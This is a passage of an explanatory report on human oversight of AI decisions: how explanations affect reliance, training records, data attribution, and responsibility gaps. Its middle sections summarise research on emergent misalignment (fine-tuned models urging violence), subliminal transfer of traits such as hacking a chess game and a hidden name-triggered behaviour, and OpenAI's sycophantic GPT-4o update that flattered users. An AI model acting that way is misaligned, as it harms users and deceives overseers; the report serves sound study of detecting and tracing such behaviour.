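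Cohen and colleagues found an exception in another experiment, in which they gave 80 people law school admission questions that the AI answered correctly six times out of ten. People who saw only the AI's answer agreed with 62.5% of its right answers and corrected 27.5% of its wrong ones. With explanations from a language model, people agreed with 89.2% and corrected 47.5%. Overall accuracy rose from 48.5% to 72.5%, above the AI's own 60%.

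The experiment was small, with 20 people in each group. Each person saw four wrong answers, so the figures for correcting errors come from 80 judgements per group. A separate experiment with visual puzzles found no significant benefit from any kind of explanation.

### Results across many experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments. On average, people with AI help did better than people alone, with a Hedges' g of 0.64 (the gap between two average scores divided by how much scores typically vary). But they did worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone (g = −0.23). Explanations made no significant difference.

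The relative skill of the person and the AI mattered much more. In one set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss, the AI was 73% accurate at both classifying birds and spotting fake hotel reviews. People working alone scored 81% on the birds, and 90% with the AI. On the reviews, they scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better by always following the AI.

A newer meta-analysis, Haag's *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (2026), isolates the effect of explanations by comparing, among 7,706 people, those who received AI advice with explanations and those who received advice alone. Explanations helped slightly (g = 0.09). If people's accuracy typically varies by 10 percentage points, this is a gain of less than one point. The effect was 0.05 and not statistically significant in studies with a low risk of bias,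 and 0.28 in studies with a high risk.

Haag also found no significant difference between explanations that score the inputs (such as SHAP), counterfactuals, and explanations that show similar cases. A lender is therefore unlikely to solve the problem by replacing SHAP with counterfactuals. But explanations can still affect decisions when their average effect is near zero, because gains when the advice is right can cancel out losses when it is wrong.

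### Why good explanations can mislead

Besides overloading people, explanations can falsely reassure them. A colleague who is unsure often hesitates or hedges, so people reasonably treat a fluent explanation as a sign that the advice is right. Khanna and colleagues argue that this sign is unreliable with language models, which write equally fluent explanations for right and wrong answers. In their experiment, explanations made students more certain even when the AI was wrong.

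*Unveiling the Hidden Layer* reports that explanations directly reduced harmful reliance on the AI but also increased it indirectly, by raising people's trust in the AI's competence and leading them to assign it more of the responsibility.

Checking advice also takes effort. A loan officer with forty files left may accept a plausible explanation without checking it. An explanation can reduce this effort if it points to something the reader can use to check the advice. For an admission test question, the reader can compare each step of an argument with the text, which may be why explanations helped in that experiment. If an AI predicts that a student will fail because they study too little, the reader can confirm the hours of study but still can't tell whether the prediction is right. Loan officers are usually in the same position, because any default would happen after they decide.

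This account does not explain all the results. Bansal and colleagues found that expert-written explanations of the AI's wrong answers reduced accuracy on admission test questions. When Cohen and colleagues reused expert explanations from that work, people corrected 36% of the AI's errors, compared with 27.5% without explanations. The experiments had different participants and control groups, and the second was small, so it is unclear which result is more typical.

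### When people relied less on wrong advice

People seem to catch more errors when they look for evidence outside the explanation. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, while sources increased reliance on right answers and reduced it on wrong ones. People also relied less on wrong answers when the explanations contained inconsistencies. Developers should therefore be careful not to hide contradictions when they polish explanations.

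Making people think before they see or accept the advice may help too. The apartment experiment in which people gave their own estimates first suggests this, and *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) cites other studies that reduced over-reliance by prompting people to think or by giving only partial explanations. Explaining the whole model in advance may also help. In *Knowing (Not) to Know*, experts who received such an explanation judged their own abilities more accurately and delegated tasks to the AI more effectively.

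Feedback is a promising but less certain remedy. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the studies that Vaccaro's team pooled. When people received explanations and learned the right answer after each case, they and the AI together tended to do better than either alone (g = 0.30). When people received explanations but no feedback, the pair did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31).

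The positive figure comes from only 24 results, and its interval includes zero. None of the studies deliberately varied the feedback, so other differences between them could explain the gap. Bansal's and Marusich's participants received feedback after every case, and explanations still did not raise their overall accuracy. Feedback is also hard to provide in lending, where a borrower may take years to default.

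### How a better average can hide worse oversight

Suppose a lender tests explanations on 1,000 old applications whose correct decisions it knows. The model is right about 800 and wrong about 200. One group of officers sees only its output, and another also sees explanations. These results are invented:

| Officers see | Correct when the model is right | Correct when the model is wrong | Correct overall |
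|---|---|---|---|
| Output only | 680 of 800 (85%) | 100 of 200 (50%) | 780 (78%) |
| Output and explanation | 760 of 800 (95%) | 60 of 200 (30%) | 820 (82%) |

Explanations raise the officers' overall accuracy by four points, and it now exceeds the model's 80%. But the officers catch 60 of the model's errors instead of 100, so explanations have made them worse at their job if the lender employs them mainly to catch errors.

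The overall gain also depends on how often the model is right. If explanations add a points of accuracy when the model is right and remove b points when it is wrong, they raise overall accuracy only if the model is right more often than

b / (a + b)

Here the threshold is a model accuracy of 20 / (10 + 20), or two thirds. If a recession cut the model's accuracy to 60% and the officers behaved as before, they would get 69% of decisions right with explanations and 71% without. The explanations would then make decisions worse just when the lender most needed its officers to notice that something was wrong. With the medical students' figures, the threshold is about 44%.

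In the lender's test, explanations prevent 80 errors and cause 40, so they do more harm than good if the errors they cause cost more than twice as much, on average, as those they prevent.

### A test protocol

The tax office's test with 40 altered flags had no control group. If inspectors catch 34 of them with explanations, the office cannot tell whether they would have caught 36 without. A fuller test would work like this:

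1. Recruit the staff who will use the system, and give them real files with known outcomes and the usual amount of time.
2. Include errors the model really made and errors that testers have planted, such as an unusual case that it scores badly.
3. Randomly assign staff to work without AI, with the model's output and confidence, or with the output, confidence and explanation. Show both AI groups the same outputs.
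4. Score the cases where the model is right separately from those where it is wrong, and record how long each decision takes.
5. Set the pass marks before anyone sees the results, including a limit on how far error-catching may fall.

Some staff should also guess the model's output before seeing it, in a separate session so that the guesses do not influence their decisions. Asking officers to make their own decision before they see the model's output may help them catch errors, so the test should include this step only if the real job will.

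The share of test files with model errors is difficult to set. Officers who see a mistake every few files may become warier than they would be at work, but if the model is wrong 5% of the time, an officer has to review about 200 files to encounter ten errors. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 50% to 30% in the share of errors officers catch, the lender needs about 90 judgements of wrong outputs in each group. Detecting a fall to 40% takes about 385. Both figures assume independent judgements, so the lender needs more if each officer contributes several.

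A separate test with members of the public is needed to see whether explanations help people contest decisions. The lender could send volunteers invented refusals, some based on a planted mistake such as the wrong income, and include reasons in only half the letters. Officials who do not know which refusals are wrong would then rule on the volunteers' objections. The lender should count how many wrong refusals and how many correct ones the officials reverse, with and without reasons.

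Such a test would still leave out part of what people want from an appeal. For *A cold, technical decision-maker*, Woodruff, Anderson and colleagues (2020) held workshops with 60 people in Finland, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants saw AI as rigid and wanted decision-makers who could go beyond the formal criteria, a quality the researchers call negotiability. An applicant with an unusual but good reason for missing payments may understand the refusal and still need an official with the power to make an exception.

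## Recording and tracing how a behaviour was learned

A loan officer who catches a model's mistake still does not know how the model came to make it. To stop the mistake from recurring, the lender has to look at the training. Reading the training data may not be enough, because language models have learned to recommend violence from examples of flawed code and to cheat at chess from lists of numbers. Developers therefore also need records of how they trained the model and ways to test which part of the training caused a behaviour.

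### Harmful answers from flawed code

Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model further, on 6,000 requests for Python code paired with answers that contained security holes and did not mention them. The model then gave harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts that it told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make money quickly, and advocated eradicating humanity. Betley's team called this emergent misalignment.

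The team also trained control models, some on secure code and some on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching purposes. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), neither control produced the effect. So the flawed code alone can't explain it. One explanation is that the model picked up the intent behind the answers, since an assistant that quietly gives people unsafe code is probably malicious in other ways too.

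How often the model misbehaved depended heavily on which questions it was asked. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the rate was 20% on eight questions that Betley's team picked afterwards for their interesting answers, but 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) reproduced the effect and extended it beyond code in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Each set of bad advice made the model broadly misaligned, and the matching good advice did not. Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones, and they are harder to catch when screening data by eye. Rewarding a model for bad answers also produced the effect, so an investigator who reads only the training examples could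 miss the cause.

The effect does not appear in every model. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models on secure and insecure code, and only two, both with more than 200 billion weights, became consistently more misaligned on the insecure code. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports a drop in alignment in all four of the model families it tested, including GPT-4.1 and the very large Qwen3.5, which fits the idea that bigger models are more susceptible.

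A single misalignment rate also leaves out much about how a model misbehaves. Domingues and colleagues tested eight models and 13 fine-tuning datasets with 3,202 prompts covering eight kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and discrimination. Models with nearly the same rate on the original eight questions could misbehave in quite different ways. Control models, trained on the same requests with good answers, hardly changed.

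A developer who sees bad behaviour vanish after a little extra training should not assume that the cause has gone. Wang and colleagues fully suppressed the misalignment caused by training a model on insecure code by training it further on about 200 harmless examples. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes a similarly fast recovery in other models, but traces most of it to differences in the length of the training answers. After the researchers evened out the lengths, models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery.

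### A preference hidden in numbers

In emergent misalignment, a careful reader could at least see that something was wrong with the data. Cloud and colleagues (2025) found a case where there is nothing to see. They called it subliminal learning: a "teacher" model with some trait produces unrelated data, and a "student" model acquires the trait from them. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with smaller open models in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. For a preference for wolves, it works like this:

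1. Tell the teacher that it loves wolves, then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
2. Throw away every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model on 10,000 of the remaining answers.
4. Ask this student about its favourite animal in 50 different ways, 100 times each.

Before training, the student model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. After training, it mentioned them in up to 50.4%, depending on the training settings, when the researchers used the model's default system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation) in both training and testing. With a prompt that called the model ChatGPT, the figure reached 97.9%. The effect largely disappeared when the training and testing prompts did not match. The student that had scored 50.4% mentioned wolves in only 12.9% of answers when tested without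 a system prompt, so a tester could easily have missed the preference.

Subliminal learning doesn't require LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by leaving the original weights alone and training a small addition to them. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) transferred a preference while training every weight of a small model called Pythia. Nief and colleagues concluded that the effect is an artefact of LoRA, and in their tests it disappeared when they trained all the weights, so it clearly depends on the training settings.

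Tang and colleagues also tested how closely related the teacher and student have to be. They counted a run as a success if the student's preference was stronger than that of every control student. The control students had learned from an unbiased teacher's numbers.

| Teacher and student | Successful runs | Median rise in successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of data | 47% | 6.0 points |
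| Different starting weights, same order of data | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different designs (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

The percentages show that a shared origin makes transfer much stronger but is not essential, though Cloud's team had suspected it might be. The percentages do not measure how often transfer would happen in practice, because the runs used many different training settings.

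Part of the signal can be how often each number appears, since a biased teacher writes some numbers slightly more often than an unbiased one. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random draws that matched only these frequencies, and the Pythia students still acquired 40% to 92% of the preference. OLMo students acquired 5% to 36%, so something else must carry most of the signal in those models. A filter that searches for words about animals will not find the signal in either case.

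More serious traits than a fondness for wolves can spread the same way. In Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues' *Beyond Owls* (2026), the teacher cheated at a chess game that it could win only by hacking, for instance by overwriting the position on the board. A student trained on the teacher's number sequences, including the probabilities the teacher gave to alternative next tokens, then tried to hack in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. Students of teachers that did not cheat tried in at most 7.3% of games, so training on numbers alone was not the cause. Another student learned to answer in French when a prompt contained a woman's name. It did so 23.5% of the time, and never for men's names.

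Developers cannot deal with this just by testing for the teacher's known traits. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students can pick up a related trait, sometimes more strongly than the teacher's own. How the teacher was trained also affects how much it passes on. When Tang and colleagues moved the statements of preference from the end to the start of the teacher's training documents, the teacher stayed about as biased but passed on much less of the bias. Developers who use model-generated data therefore need to know which model generated it, what instructions that model had, and how it was trained.

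### What to write down

Developers have to save most of this information during training, because they cannot recover it later. Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, argue that a useful record covers the whole process, from commissioning a system to investigating its effects, and includes what people decided as well as what the software did. They add "unwitting opacity" to Burrell's three sources of opacity. It occurs when staff don't record something because they don't realise anyone will need it.

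For the training itself, a reasonably complete record would contain the following:

| Record | What an investigator can do with it |
|---|---|
| Data sources, versions, filters and exclusions | Rebuild the data, or leave out one source |
| The model, instructions and settings behind any generated data | Look for traits the student could have acquired |
| Labelling instructions, and who applied them | Separate a rule people followed from a habit they had |
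| Every reward signal and its weight | Work out what training favoured, intentionally or not |
| Code, software versions, random seeds and order of data | Repeat the same training run |
| Checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) | Find out when the behaviour appeared |
| Evaluations at each stage, with questions and scoring rules | Compare results that are really comparable |
| Each change, the reason for it and who approved it | Connect the behaviour to a decision |

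Random seeds are the numbers from which software generates its "random" choices, such as a model's starting weights. Three of Schreiber and Goldstein's 12 models became significantly misaligned with one seed but not with another. A developer who retrains a model without the original seed and sees no problem cannot tell whether the problem is fixed or the new seed happened to avoid it. Data splits can also be lost, as when Amsterdam could not reproduce the one for its welfare-screening model.

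Saving checkpoints, which are copies of the model made during training, takes few resources compared with the training itself. A checkpoint of a model with 8 billion weights takes up about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so a hundred checkpoints need about 1.6 terabytes. To resume training exactly from a checkpoint, the developer must also save the internal state of the training program, which can be several times larger than the weights.

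Cobbe and colleagues also warn against saving and disclosing everything. Investigators may not find what matters in a huge archive, and the archive can threaten people's privacy. But an incomplete record may mislead them about where a fault lies. If a lender records its data carefully but not its rewards, its investigators will tend to blame the data. The table's last column can help developers decide what to keep. If nobody can name a use for an item, they can probably leave it out.

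### What published documents leave out

In 2018, Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets for datasets, modelled on those that come with electronic components. In a datasheet, a dataset's creators answer set questions about why they made it, what it contains, how they collected, cleaned and labelled it, and what it should and should not be used for. A reader of a datasheet for the insecure code would have learned that the code had security holes, but not that a model trained on it might recommend violence. A datasheet for the number lists would help only if it named the teacher and included the teacher's instructions.

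Model cards, which Mitchell and colleagues introduced in 2019, describe a finished model's intended uses, the data its developers tested it on, and its results for different groups of people. They help people decide whether to use the model, but they usually contain little about its training, such as which rewards the developers tried, what they changed halfway through, or which checkpoints they rejected.

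The EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content since August 2025, though models already on the market by then have until August 2027. Under the European Commission's template, developers name large public datasets, describe private ones in general terms, and list the most heavily scraped web domains, normally the top 10% by amount of content. They also say which models produced any synthetic data, which is helpful given the findings on subliminal learning. But the summary is mainly meant for copyright holders and others with legal interests in the data. It does not list individual documents, and it leaves out the order of the data, the labelling instructions and the rewards. A dataset as small as Betley's 6,000 examples would not be noticeable in a summary that covers trillions of words of training data.

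Even these limited disclosures are patchy. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores AI companies out of 100 on what they publish. In the December 2025 edition the average was 40, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The researchers had revised their criteria and added companies, so the fall does not measure a change in disclosure alone. Training data was again among the subjects companies published least about. A company with a high score may still be unable to trace a behaviour, because it can disclose its sources without knowing which of them caused a problem.

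### Estimating what one example changed

With a full record, a developer could remove one example, retrain the model and see what changes. Nobody can do this for each of millions of examples, so researchers estimate the result, a practice called training-data attribution. Its standard tool, the influence function, estimates something narrower, which is how the output would change if an example counted slightly more in training.

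A simple example is a model with one weight, w, that predicts w for every case. Its three training examples have true values (y) of 2, 3 and 7, and its error on each is ½(w − y)². Training settles on w = 4, the average, because the slopes of the three errors there (2, 1 and −3) add up to zero.

Now let the example with the value 7 count slightly more, by an amount ε:

1. The slope of that example's error is −3, so the extra weight adds −3ε to the total, and the slopes no longer cancel out.
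2. The weight w has to move until they do. Each slope rises by 1 when w rises by 1, so the total rises by 3. This rate is called the curvature.
3. To cancel −3ε, w must therefore rise by 3ε / 3 = ε.
4. The model's output is w, so the output also rises by ε.

For a model with many weights, the same steps give

change in output ≈ −ε × g_qᵀ H⁻¹ g_z

Here g_z lists the slopes of the example's error with respect to each weight, g_q lists the slopes of the output with respect to the same weights, and H is a table of curvatures for every pair of weights. In the tiny model, the formula gives −ε × 1 × ⅓ × (−3) = ε, as before.

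Removing the example means setting ε to −1, so the formula predicts that w will fall from 4 to 3. Retraining on the two remaining examples gives 2.5. The estimate is poor because removing one of three examples is a large change. With 100 copies of each example, removing a single 7 lowers w by 0.01003, close to the 0.01 that the formula predicts.

For a network with a billion weights, H has a billion billion entries, far too many to compute or invert. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) compared three methods that avoid computing H in full. The crudest, GradSim, ignores the curvature and checks whether the training example and the output would push the weights in similar directions. TrackStar estimates the curvature from how the slopes vary together across examples. K-FAC approximates the curvature of each layer separately, using two much smaller tables. The researchers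 also compressed the lists of slopes and scored a sample of about five million sentences instead of the whole training text.

The formula also assumes that training has reached a true minimum of the error, as it did in the tiny model. Developers rarely train large networks that far, and the error around the final weights is often not bowl-shaped. So even calculating H exactly would not guarantee a good estimate.

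### How well the estimates work

To check attribution scores, researchers remove random parts of the training data, retrain the model, and see whether the scores predicted which removals would change the output most. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) removed a random 1% of the data each time. For a small image classifier, the best earlier methods achieved a correlation of 0.25 between predicted and actual results. For a language model with about 2 billion weights, those methods did no better than guessing.

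Their own method, MAGIC, scored 0.96 and 0.97. It works backwards through every update of the actual training run, without using H, and calculates how a small change in each example's weight would have carried through to the end. The developer must keep the model's starting weights and the order of the data fixed. In some cases the developer must also adjust the training procedure beforehand so that small changes in the data have small, regular effects.

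To reach this near-perfect accuracy, MAGIC needs a separate pass back through training for every output it explains, and each pass takes about as much computation as the training itself (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, 2026). Chen and colleagues reduce the computation by tracing mixtures of outputs and estimating the individual scores from those, with some loss of accuracy. For one serious incident, a developer might well consider a full pass worthwhile. The tests also removed a random 1% of examples, whereas an investigator will often want to know the effect of a whole data source, and removing one is a larger, non-random change.

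Most people who trace how language models learned a behaviour still use the estimates that need less computation. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which these estimates only weakly matched the effects of removing or reweighting data. They may still help to find relevant examples. Sindlinger and colleagues tested this by training small language models with and without sentences that showed a particular grammatical pattern or fact. They confirmed that the models had needed those sentences to learn it, then checked whether the sentences were among the ten examples with the highest scores.

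| What the model learned | Share of the top ten that showed it, best method |
|---|---|
| "There are few cars", not "there are all cars" | 86% |
| Words such as "anymore" that need a negative | Up to 51% |
| "The boy hurt himself", not "herself" | 30% |
| Facts, such as a country's capital | 26% to 35% |

Many of the other examples were indirectly relevant, such as "the boy hurt his knee" for the pattern with "himself". An ordinary keyword search scored 100% on that pattern, much better than any influence method. The figures also somewhat overstate how well the methods would work in a real investigation, because the researchers ranked examples by how much more they supported the right sentence than a matching wrong one, and investigators often have no such pair.

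The estimates get worse when many documents teach the same thing. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, taught a model invented facts so that they knew exactly which documents were responsible. The TRAK method found about 90% of those documents when there was one per fact, but less than 10% when there were 50. A method related to K-FAC fell from 70% to 45%. Keyword search remained strong throughout, though the unique invented names gave it an advantage.

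Yu and colleagues found that part of the reason is a factor of 1 − p in the slope of the model's usual training error, where p is the probability the model gives the correct next word. When p is 99%, this factor multiplies the slope by 0.01. Once the model has learned a fact well, the words that state it most clearly may therefore add almost nothing to a document's score, and averaging over the whole document dilutes their contribution further. Dropping the factor and counting only the highest-scoring words raised the share of documents found by 35 to 72 percentage points.

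A developer can choose among many attribution methods to get the answer it prefers, just as a lender can choose between SHAP and LIME. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that people acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports their claims about the data. Attribution built into the model, as in Madsen and colleagues' Steerling-8B, still has to be checked by retraining.

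### Comparing checkpoints and retraining

Checkpoints can narrow the search before anyone scores individual examples. Schreiber and Goldstein saved a copy of each model every few steps and compared the version trained on insecure code with the version trained on secure code. In one run of DeepSeek-V3.1, the insecure-code version had learned 93% of the coding task by step 8 of 40. Its answers to other questions were not yet significantly worse than those of the secure-code version, but they deteriorated sharply afterwards. In five of the seven runs that became misaligned, stopping early would have avoided the detectable misalignment while preserving at least 90% of the task learning. However, each comparison used only 720 answers per model, so the lack of a significant difference does not establish that the earlier checkpoints were safe.

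Developers can also compare the internal activity of two versions of a model. Wang and colleagues measured 2.1 million internal features of GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning on bad advice, and listed those whose activity had risen most. They then strengthened and weakened the features at the top of the list to see which changed the model's behaviour. A feature for a toxic persona had the strongest effect, and its activity was sometimes a sign of a problem before one appeared in the model's answers.

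Such a feature shows what changed, and researchers can then look for its origin in the training data. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents for text that activated similar features in four open models, and found stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably make the models misaligned, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material did. Only this retraining showed that the documents' subject matter was not enough to cause the misalignment. The researchers also had to search a substitute collection, because the models' developers had not disclosed the real training data.

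Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, give the best example of tracing followed by a proper test. They trained a model on 5,900 pieces of bad career advice, after which about 45% of its answers to test questions were misaligned. They scored each example's influence on this behaviour, removed a fifth of the examples, and retrained the model 12 times with different seeds and orderings.

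| Examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | About 45% |
| A random fifth | About 45% |
| The most influential fifth | About 40% |
| The least influential fifth | Almost 55% |

The scores contain some information, because removing examples at random changed almost nothing, but they did not identify a small set of examples responsible for the misalignment. Removing the worst-scoring fifth of the data left most of the misalignment in place, and training on just 5% of the data, even chosen at random, was enough to produce the full effect. A developer in this position has to discard the whole dataset. The scores also worked best on the model that had produced them, so tracing a behaviour in a small model is only a rough guide to a large one.

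The tax office's detector might train in minutes, so the office can retrain it directly instead of relying on estimates. Suppose, with invented figures, that the office suspects an old campaign against restaurants has made the detector flag too many of them. It trains the detector ten times on all the data, and the share of restaurants flagged varies between 9.0% and 9.6%. Ten runs without the campaign's records give 6.1% to 6.8%. Ten more, with the same number of randomly chosen records removed instead, give 8.9% to 9.7%. The campaign's records therefore raised the rate, since neither chance nor the smaller dataset explains the difference. These runs don't show whether restaurants really do cheat more often, which the office can learn only by inspecting a random sample.

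### OpenAI's inquiry into an overly agreeable model

Developers seldom publish inquiries into their own training. One of the most informative is *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, which OpenAI released in May 2025. It examines the 25 April update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

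The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of feedback, memory and newer data. One of them added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI noted that users sometimes favour more agreeable answers, and believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

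Testing one change at a time can miss this pattern. Suppose a model agrees with 10% of users' false statements, and that each of three changes alone raises this to 12%, while all three together raise it to 30%. A developer who tests the changes separately would approve all of them. Eight training runs, one for each possible combination of the changes, would reveal the interaction, though repeating each run with several seeds would require more. OpenAI's account does not report any such comparison. Its explanation is plausible, and the company was in the best position to judge, but it has not published a test of that explanation.

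The account is more useful for understanding why nobody stopped the release. Results from OpenAI's standard evaluations and a trial with a small number of users looked good. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no evaluation for sycophancy and relied on the results it had. It has since said that it will treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds to block a release, even when the evidence is a tester's impression. Because OpenAI recorded the testers' impressions, it could trace the release to a human decision, which no analysis of the weights would have shown.

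## Assigning responsibility for behaviour nobody foresaw

OpenAI could trace its overly agreeable model to a decision to release it, but the people who made that decision may not have been able to foresee the result, so tracing it does not settle who deserves blame. Whether or not anyone does, an organisation can decide in advance who will answer for a system's behaviour, and can keep the records they will need.

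### The argument for a responsibility gap

Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, gave the standard version of the argument in 2004:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and had enough control over what happened.
2. A learning machine comes to behave in ways that neither its maker nor its operator can predict or control.
3. So it is unfair to hold either of them responsible for that behaviour.

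Matthias concludes that society must either stop using such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face harms for which nobody is responsible.

The operator of an ordinary machine is responsible for what it does when it works as the manual describes, and the manufacturer is responsible if it does something else. If you burn your house down with a candle, it is your fault, but if the candle explodes, it is the manufacturer's. No manual can list everything a learning machine will do. In one of Matthias's examples, a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since installation. The lift also learns by trial and error, so some errors are unavoidable.

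The argument is strongest for machines that keep learning while people use them. Many credit models stay fixed between releases, so a lender can test the exact model it will use. Suppose the tests show that the model wrongly refuses 4% of creditworthy applicants, and 50,000 creditworthy people apply each year. The lender then knows that it will wrongly refuse about 2,000 people a year, although it doesn't know which ones. Matthias rejects this kind of answer because a statistic is no guarantee against a particular error. That seems too strict, since we blame people who speed through a town even though they don't know whom they will hit.

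Statistics only help with errors that somebody thought to measure. Developers had little reason to check whether fine-tuning a model on flawed code would make it recommend violence until 2025, when Betley and colleagues published an experiment showing that it could. A developer who skips that check now has a much weaker excuse.

### Deploying an unpredictable system is a choice

Matthias concedes in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling learning lifts without a proper warning. He calls this "a different point", but his critics think it is the main one.

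In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) give the example of a commander who sends a weapon on a mission knowing that it is unpredictable. The weapon kills civilians, and although the commander could not foresee those particular deaths, he or she chose to use it despite that knowledge. The same goes for a manager who puts a car on public roads knowing that nobody can adequately predict its behaviour. They are less sure about the responsibility of the engineers, who have less say in such decisions.

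In *The fallacy of inscrutability*, Kroll (2018) argues that an organisation that uses a system has judged it fit for some purpose, and that outsiders can examine the reasons for that judgement without understanding how the system works. Kroll writes that calling the effects unforeseeable "pre-apologizes" for the system's failures. Doctors can't foresee every outcome either, but we still punish those who fall below the standard of care, and Kroll wants to call the use of inadequate technology malpractice. One example of such technology is a credit model that relies on how well applicants dress. Clothes may correlate with income, but they do not make anyone creditworthy and are easy to change, so a competent review would reject the model.

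Kroll also calls inscrutability a choice, which goes too far for large language models, since nobody yet knows how to build an equally capable one that people can fully understand. But developers do choose where to use such a model and how much to test it. Kroll's argument therefore supports blaming people who deployed a system on poor evidence, but not those who had good evidence and were unlucky.

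Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller accept that nobody may be to blame in such cases. Bridges occasionally collapse although everyone took reasonable precautions, and they would tolerate similar failures from AI if its makers had reduced the risk as far as technically feasible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that nobody has yet settled what reasonable precautions are for AI, and that engineers should not settle it alone. They point out that courts judging medical negligence have been moving away from relying only on the profession's opinion.

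Another option is for somebody to accept responsibility beforehand. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2022) mentions a proposal that a person of sufficiently high standing do this for military robots, and pledges by some makers of self-driving cars to answer for any accidents. Victims then know whom to approach, and the person who made the pledge has a strong reason to reject a system they do not trust, although the pledge does not make them deserve blame. This works only if they have the power to reject the system.

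### Four connected gaps

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think Matthias's argument covers only the first of four connected problems. Solving one often requires work on the others, so they want a single approach to all four.

| Gap | Example | What could help |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability: nobody fairly deserves blame | A car crash that no driver, programmer or regulator could have predicted or prevented | Duties assigned beforehand to people who know the system's limits |
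| Moral accountability: people cannot explain their own decisions to each other | A doctor who cannot give a patient the reasons for a diagnosis | Tools and training that show the doctor what part the system played |
| Public accountability: citizens cannot get an explanation from a public body | A benefits office whose contractor keeps its software secret | Officials who understand the system and must answer for it themselves |
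| Active responsibility: people do not see, or cannot fulfil, their duty to prevent harm | A manager who considers only the technical benefits | Training, motivation and the authority to act |

A better explanation of the model might help a doctor, but would do little about a manager who thinks preventing harm is someone else's job. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci therefore consider explainable AI neither sufficient nor necessary for closing responsibility gaps. Experts may be able to explain a crash months later even though nobody could have predicted it. A commander is to blame for using an unpredictable weapon even if no one can explain how it chose its target.

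They also point out that these gaps are older than machine learning. Large organisations have long caused harm through many small contributions, none of which seems serious enough to blame anyone for. AI adds contributors, such as the suppliers of data and software, and makes their contributions harder to follow.

Their own proposal includes a condition they call tracing. For every relevant action of the system, at least one person involved in its design or use must understand what it can and cannot do, know that others may rightly hold them responsible, and be able to live up to that responsibility. A company does not meet this condition if the engineers who understand the model have no authority and the director who has authority does not understand it.

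### Turning accountability into a procedure

The definition of accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum comes from the political scientist Mark Bovens. A lender can turn each part of it into something to set up, and look for signs that it is missing:

| Part of the definition | What the lender sets up | Sign that it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | One named owner for each stage | Two departments each thought the other had approved the model |
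| Forum | A regulator, court or reviewer outside the owner's control | The owner can dismiss the reviewer |
| Duty to explain and justify | Decision logs, and written reasons for using the model | The account describes the model but nobody's decisions |
| Questions | A right to request records, rerun decisions and interview staff | The lender chooses which cases the reviewer sees |
| Judgement | Standards fixed before anything goes wrong | Nobody can say what would count as a failure |
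| Consequences | Corrected decisions, compensation, withdrawal of the model | The report changes nothing |

The right account depends on the forum that receives it. Cobbe and colleagues list the five kinds of forum that Bovens distinguishes: elected representatives, courts, regulators and auditors, professional peers, and the public. A court may need the complete record of one refusal, while a regulator may learn more from a year's refusals broken down by age group.

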